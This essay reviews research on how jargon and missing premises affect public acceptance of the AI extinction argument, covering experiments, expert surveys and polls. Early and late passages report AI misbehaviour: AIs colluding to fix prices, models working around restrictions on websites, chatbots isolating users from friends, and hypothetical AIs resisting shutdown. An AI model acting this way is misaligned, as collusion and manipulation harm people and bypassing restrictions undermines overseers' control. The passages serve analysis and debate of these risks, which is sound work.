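The book's longest story, about a rogue AI called Sable, also divided readers. One LessWrong member reported that many people considered it one of the weaker parts, but that Yudkowsky did better when he asked interviewers to play the rogue AI. An interviewer who has to decide what the AI does next will probably think of hiding, making copies and getting money without hearing the term "instrumental convergence". The exercise can't show that a real AI would have the rogue AI's goal, because the interviewer receives that goal as part of the game.

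### Incidents in place of thought experiments

In May 2024, Wright and Shapira spent more than fifteen minutes of Wright's episode on a chapter titled "Are there real-world examples of AI going rogue?" Two years later, Wright told Shapira that the evidence had come in, both from laboratory studies and from "the wild". He described an experiment in which two AIs, each running a company, were told to maximize profit and could message each other. Without anyone suggesting it, they agreed to fix prices, which would have broken competition law.

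Real incidents can replace some of the stranger thought experiments. In 2023 Yudkowsky had to ask people to imagine an AI that gets around its makers' safeguards. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction when they should have stopped (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*).

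An incident helps most when the speaker connects it to a particular step. On Modern Wisdom, Yudkowsky responded to the objection to step 2, that a machine is just "a more powerful toaster oven" and can't have preferences. He described chatbots that draw a user into delusions and then, when friends tell the user to get some sleep, explain why the user shouldn't listen to them. He said nobody can see whether the AI wants this, but from the outside it defends the state it has produced, much as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. Listeners can accept this description without believing that the chatbot has feelings or a plan.

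The same incidents don't show that an AI could defeat humanity. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Lehmann (2026) interviewed Kaplan, a sceptic, about what the rogue-agent incidents did and didn't show. When a model works around a restriction to finish its task, that is good evidence that AIs find ways round obstacles, but much weaker evidence that they have goals of their own, because the task may be the one that people gave it.

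## What experiments and surveys show about jargon and agreement

People who put the doom argument into plainer words usually assume that unfamiliar words drive listeners away, and many also assume that listeners who understand the argument are more likely to accept it. Communication researchers have tested the first assumption repeatedly, though mostly with short written texts on other subjects. The evidence on the second comes from a few small surveys.

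### Unfamiliar words and their definitions

Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, asked 650 American adults to read three-sentence paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and 3D bioprinting. Half read versions with ten technical terms per paragraph, and the rest read the same information in everyday words. For example, according to Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), the first group read that the surgical robot succeeds because of "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", while the second read that it succeeds because of "programming that makes the robot's movements more precise and less shaky".

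After each paragraph, people rated their processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to take in, whether or not they understood it. On a seven-point scale, the technical versions averaged 4.57 and the plain ones 5.27. That gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen reader of the plain version would have found the text easier than a randomly chosen reader of the technical version about 69% of the time.

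Some participants could also see a definition by holding the mouse over an underlined term. The definitions used the same words as the plain version but made no measurable difference to fluency. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, told Ohio State University that difficult words signal to people that they don't belong, and that by the time they read the definition, they already feel the message isn't for them.

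The result may simply reflect how the experiment measured fluency. One statement on the fluency scale was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me". Someone who has just looked up "laparoscopy" knows what it means, but the word is still new to them, so a definition should hardly change their answer. Readers also had to choose to look at the definitions, and Bullock and colleagues didn't measure how well anyone understood the text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a podcast guest would waste time by defining "utility function".

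People who had access to the definitions did support the technologies more, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. Bullock and colleagues were testing whether removing jargon makes a text easier to read, which makes people less inclined to argue with it and so more willing to accept it. Removing jargon raised support by only 0.08 points through this chain. The researchers warn that they can't be sure of the order of causes, since people answered all the questions in one sitting.

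A second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, which Shulman led, reports other answers from the same 650 people. Those who had read jargon said they were less interested in science, knew less about it and were less qualified to discuss it. Defining the terms didn't help here either. Both papers use the same experiment, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

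### Who gets the blame for a difficult text

In the 2019 experiment, jargon also made the technologies seem slightly riskier, again by lowering fluency and increasing resistance. That is a problem for someone who wants the public to accept surgical robots, but a doom proponent wants people to think AI is dangerous. Jargon might make listeners resist the speaker while also making them more uneasy about AI.

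*Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a later experiment by Bullock in which more than 1,000 people imagined serving on a jury and read testimony in a fraud case. Half read about "fraudulent conveyances" and "insolvency litigation", while the others read about "debt transfers" and "bankruptcy trials". The group that read the jargon found the testimony harder to process and voted guilty more often. They were also less sure of their performance as jurors and trusted the judicial system less. The university doesn't report how many more guilty verdicts there were.

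In *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car?*, Braccia explains the result as misplaced blame. Jurors feel uncomfortable because the words are hard, but they conclude that something about the defendant is suspicious. The result puzzled Braccia at first. As a prosecutor, Braccia used to ask police officers who testified that a suspect had "alighted from the vehicle" whether they meant that he ran away from the car, and jurors seemed grateful. If jargon helps to convict people, that habit should have hurt the prosecution. Braccia argues that confused jurors may lean towards guilt for a moment but are harder to persuade of a whole case.

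Legal terms can also add authority. Hansford and Coe (2019), in *Linguistic Complexity, Information Processing, and Public Acceptance of Supreme Court Decisions*, found that complicated language could make people less willing to accept a court decision, but that legal terms made them more willing. People expect courts to use legal language, but it's less clear that they expect someone predicting AI doom to use terms from decision theory.

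### Urgent topics and familiar terms

Jargon doesn't always make a text feel harder. In *Don't dumb it down*, Shulman and Bullock (2020) describe an online experiment with 393 Americans, run between 24 March and 4 April 2020, when most states were in the early stages of lockdown. Each participant read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with about 130 people per topic. Each topic had two versions, one with 20 technical terms and one with simpler words in their place.

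Jargon lowered fluency by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale for emergency policy and by 0.47 points for floods. For COVID-19, fluency rose by 0.11 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Shulman and Bullock concluded that people who urgently want information will tolerate difficult words.

Their results don't fully establish this. The difference between COVID-19 and emergency policy was statistically significant, but the difference between COVID-19 and floods just missed significance. The COVID-19 terms may also have been more familiar to begin with, since the researchers took their terms from health agencies and news outlets when the news was full of the virus.

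Shulman and Bullock's figures also contain a result that complicates the usual advice. They divided jargon's effect on the message's credibility into a part that passed through fluency and a part that didn't. The second part was positive, at 0.35 points. Adding the two gives a rough total for each topic:

| Topic | Effect on fluency | Effect on credibility through fluency | Other effect on credibility | Total effect on credibility |
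|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.35 | +0.40 |
| Flood risk | −0.47 | −0.16 | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Emergency policy | −0.74 | −0.22 | +0.35 | +0.13 |

So jargon made two of the texts harder to read but, on balance, made none of them less credible. The totals are approximate because the analysis assumes the 0.35 is the same for every topic. The smaller totals may not differ reliably from zero. Perhaps technical words both annoyed and impressed readers.

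Human extinction would seem more urgent than COVID-19 only to someone who thinks it might happen soon. A listener who has just come across the idea doesn't have that reason to work out what "corrigibility" means. If urgency does make jargon less of a barrier, the effect is strongest among people who already agree.

The kind of jargon also matters. In a 2024 experiment, 209 people read an article about a lung cancer drug trial, either with or without terms for scientific methods, such as "random assignment" and "ecological validity". The researchers expected the terms to make the article feel harder to read, but overall they made no clear difference. The researchers noted that people learn many words of this kind at school. The terms did seem to make the article harder to read for liberals but not for conservatives, though the researchers hadn't predicted this pattern and it may not hold up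 in a larger sample.

A listener could misunderstand a sentence about "alignment" or "dignity" and still rate it as very easy to understand, and a fluency scale would record this as a success.

### When jargon covers a gap

The experiments described so far used texts with roughly the same information in every version. Answers in the interviews, however, often lacked a premise, and technical terms may have a different effect in such answers. Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* reports nine relevant experiments with 6,698 participants.

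Researchers compared complete explanations with circular ones, which merely restate what they are supposed to explain. In one circular explanation, some candy gives off sparks because crushing it can produce visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. This still doesn't explain why crushing candy produces light, but people rated it 0.68 points more satisfying. Adding jargon to a complete explanation made it no more satisfying, and replacing plain words with jargon made it 0.39 points less satisfying.

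When jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people were more satisfied with it even though they found it harder to comprehend. Invented words such as "dryholysis" worked too, so the readers can't have been learning anything from the terms. Participants noticed that the circular explanations had something missing, but they noticed it less when the explanations contained jargon. Cruz and Lombrozo think people assume that the technical words fill the gap.

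Shulman, who led the 2020 paper on the harm jargon does, accepted the finding in a comment for *Nature*. In *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading*, Rogers and Shulman (2025) write that jargon affects readers' perception of an explanation differently from their understanding of it.

When Yudkowsky said on Bankless that informed critics "lack security mindset", a listener who didn't know the phrase might have assumed that it explained why the critics disagreed, and stopped wondering. Such listeners wouldn't complain online about jargon, because they wouldn't know they had missed anything.

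Asking people to explain something themselves helps correct the mistake. After participants tried to write their own explanations, their satisfaction with circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while their satisfaction with circular explanations in plain words rose slightly. This supports the advice to have a stranger explain the argument back, since a stranger who only says that it made sense may just be satisfied by the jargon.

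In an online survey of 1,192 people, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025) found no evidence that plain words make people overestimate how much they understand, which some researchers have worried about. Avoiding jargon also made readers think better of the author's honesty and good intentions. If these results apply to podcasts, Yudkowsky had little to lose by saying "grids of numbers nobody can read".

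### From a paragraph to a long interview

Shulman and Bullock put 20 technical terms into a main passage of 105 words, about one every five words. The six phrases that Yudkowsky left unexplained at first use on Bankless came up 24 times in the interview and its follow-up. The interview alone lasted over 104 minutes, or at least 15,600 words at 150 words a minute, so these phrases came up less than once every 650 words. Even if counting other idioms doubled or tripled that rate, jargon would still be far more frequent in the experimental texts than in the interview.

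Readers of those texts also had no one to ask, whereas a podcast host can interrupt, as Harris did when he wanted "orthogonal" explained. A term that comes up eight times in an evening may stop feeling strange. On the other hand, readers can go back over a sentence, but a driver who misses a step in a podcast usually doesn't rewind. The participants were paid to finish, so a 20-minute experiment can't show how many podcast listeners would stop listening.

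At least one experiment has tested jargon in speech. In *Effects of Jargon and Source Accent on Receptivity to Science Communication*, Dayton and Dragojevic (2024) played Americans a recording of a speaker describing science, with or without jargon, in either a standard American or a Hispanic accent. Jargon made the speaker harder to follow in both accents, but it reduced the speaker's credibility and listeners' inclination to look for more information only when the accent was Hispanic. Jargon might therefore make an American guest like Yudkowsky harder to follow without making him less credible. But unlike an AI doom interview, the recordings had one speaker and no host, and they weren't about anyone dying.

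These experiments best support a narrow claim, that a high concentration of unfamiliar words usually makes a short text feel harder to read. They are much weaker evidence that jargon explains why people reject a conclusion. Listeners who are told that everyone will die have other reasons to resist.

### Experts who had not heard the terms

If missing background keeps people from accepting the argument, people who know the ideas should be more worried. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found such a relationship. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.) The experts rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and their agreement with nine statements about risk.

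They knew much less about the safety ideas. Here are the shares who had never heard of an idea or had only heard of it:

| Idea | All experts | Academics only |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |

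At least 37% of the experts in Field's paper had heard of instrumental convergence, because the table shows that 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew at least a little about it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" it, but elsewhere in the paper 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well, which is presumably the correct description. Anyone who reads only the abstract will think the gap in knowledge is larger than it was.

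Experts who knew less about instrumental convergence were more likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity was associated with only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The difference was larger for some questions. Of the experts who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

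Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. But the reverse could also be true, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it. The safety researchers, who made up only 9% of respondents, illustrate this, since most came from a fellowship on AI risk that Field also attended. On average, they rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Even a small group can produce much of a weak correlation if its members know all the terms and are very worried.

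Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten answered, which adds to the doubt. If well-read sceptics didn't answer because they were tired of the subject, the results would overstate the link between knowledge and worry.

Field's survey also tested this more directly with a small experiment. Each expert read one of four texts. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose a little after the reading, but not enough to show that the texts had caused it. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, it doesn't support the view that more background would have changed these experts' minds.

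The experts also didn't need to know the term to agree with the idea. Most of them didn't know "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. That claim is close to step 5 of the seven.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a public lecture at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, before and after the event. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of the 89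 people whose two surveys they could match.

| Familiarity with the argument | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had never heard of the argument. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the averages. The newcomers' 12-point rise therefore means that nine of the 15 moved up about 20 points each, typically to the next range. None of the ten experts moved up, and two moved down.

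This is the best evidence that a short explanation can change newcomers' minds, and it fits the complaint that Yudkowsky's interviews wasted an opportunity. Thirteen minutes isn't much longer than the five-minute case that the listener on The Motte wanted. But a sceptic could read the same table as showing that the argument works best on people who haven't heard the replies to it. Kestin asked, for instance, whether an AI trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Kestin and Soares think experts may have been better placed to appreciate that question. Or the experts may have heard everything before and had no reason to change their answers. Only two people changed their answers, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

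The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their average estimate was already 50.5% before it began. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt they should give a higher number the second time. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study.

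Nobody tested whether the audience understood the argument, which is the most important question for the dispute about jargon. The newcomers' confidence in their estimates rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. They may have become more confident because they had followed all the steps, or they may have been like the readers who found "charged leptons" satisfying.

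The Harvard results don't fit easily with Field's. Before the lecture, people who knew more about the argument weren't noticeably more worried than those who knew less, and afterwards they were less worried. Everyone at the lecture had some interest in the subject, which may have hidden a relationship that exists in the wider population. Still, the results show that familiarity and worry don't always go together.

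### Wording, substance and public worry

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a different feature of language, describing AI as if it were a person. They recruited Americans online, gave them seven or eight pages of articles and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. For example, some read that nobody fully understands how large AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

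Hou and colleagues found that the choice between two wordings hardly mattered. They compared 13 measures of opinion, including who is to blame for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. On 12 of them, the data favoured no difference between the wordings, and the last was inconclusive. Neither wording was jargon, so the result can't show that terms like "corrigibility" are harmless, but it does count against the idea that people's views of AI depend heavily on a speaker's choice of words.

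Another 97 of the 815 read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI in one session. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the first change was real than if there was none. For the second change, the figure was about 37. The result was inconclusive for views on losing control of AI, the opinion closest to Yudkowsky's argument. This part of the experiment compared people only with themselves before the reading, and the questions about losing control were different before and after.

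Many members of the public are worried about AI without having read any such articles. In September 2026, 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned), according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Probably few of them could define instrumental convergence, since most of Field's experts had at best heard of it.

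The people polled may not be worried about the same thing as Yudkowsky, though. When asked which was more worrying, 52% chose people who use AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. The first answer resembles the view of the father in *Too Many Metaphors*, who pictured a person in charge of the tool. Being concerned that something "could potentially" happen is also much weaker than expecting it.

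Political identity seems to matter too. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% recently, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could hear the same podcasts, so it seems unlikely that better explanations of the seven steps reached only liberals. At least part of the change probably has other causes, such as opinions of AI companies or the politicians who support them.

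### An experiment that would separate words from premises

No study described here varies a speaker's words and premises separately and then checks whether people can restate the argument. An experiment could do this with four recordings of the same scripted interview. Two would use insider terms and two would use plain words. Within each pair, one recording would state the premises and the other would leave them out. A passage on why an AI would resist shutdown might go like this:

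| | Premise omitted | Premise stated |
|---|---|---|
| Insider terms | Whatever its utility function, it won't be corrigible. | Whatever its utility function, it won't be corrigible, because shutdown lowers its expected utility. |
| Plain words | Whatever it wants, it won't let us switch it off. | Whatever it wants, it won't let us switch it off, because it can't get what it wants once it's off. |

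The recordings that leave premises out would be shorter, so they would need harmless extra material, such as a few minutes about the guest's career. The listeners should be people who haven't read about AI risk, and each would hear one recording, chosen at random.

Afterwards the researchers would measure agreement and understanding separately. For agreement, they would ask each listener how likely each step is and how likely extinction is. For understanding, they would use the paraphrase test. Judges who accept the argument would score each paraphrase from 0 to 7 against a list of the steps, without knowing which recording the listener had heard. Half the listeners should give their opinions first and half should paraphrase first, because Cruz and Lombrozo found that trying to explain something changes how people rate it. The researchers should also record when people stop listening and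 keep those people in the results. Dropping everyone who gives up or fails a comprehension test, though sensible in other experiments, would remove the listeners the complaint is about.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they want to catch a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between insider terms and plain words. If paraphrase scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.6 points, a little more than half a step of the argument. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (what statisticians call 80% power), the total is:

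N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.3² = 4 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 348

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% power. About 350 people, or 88 per recording, would therefore be enough. The same group can also test the effect of stating premises, since only half of them hear the premises.

To test whether the two faults make each other worse, the researchers would need about four times as many people, or 1,400. That would be enough to detect whether jargon does 0.3 standard deviations more harm when premises are missing than when the speaker states them. The larger study would be worth the trouble because Cruz and Lombrozo's results suggest that insider terms could hide a missing premise. Listeners to the first version in the table might then feel satisfied but be unable to explain why an AI would resist.

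Effects on agreement might be even smaller. Bullock and colleagues attributed 0.08 points of support to easier reading, which is about 0.07 standard deviations. An experiment would need around 5,800 people to detect a difference that small. If an experiment with 350 listeners found that plain words didn't change agreement, it would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Either measure could easily change without the other. If stating the premises improved people's paraphrases but didn't change their agreement, listeners would be rejecting an argument they understood, as Hanson and Pope do. If plain words raised agreement without improving the paraphrases, the speaker would have become more persuasive but no better understood.
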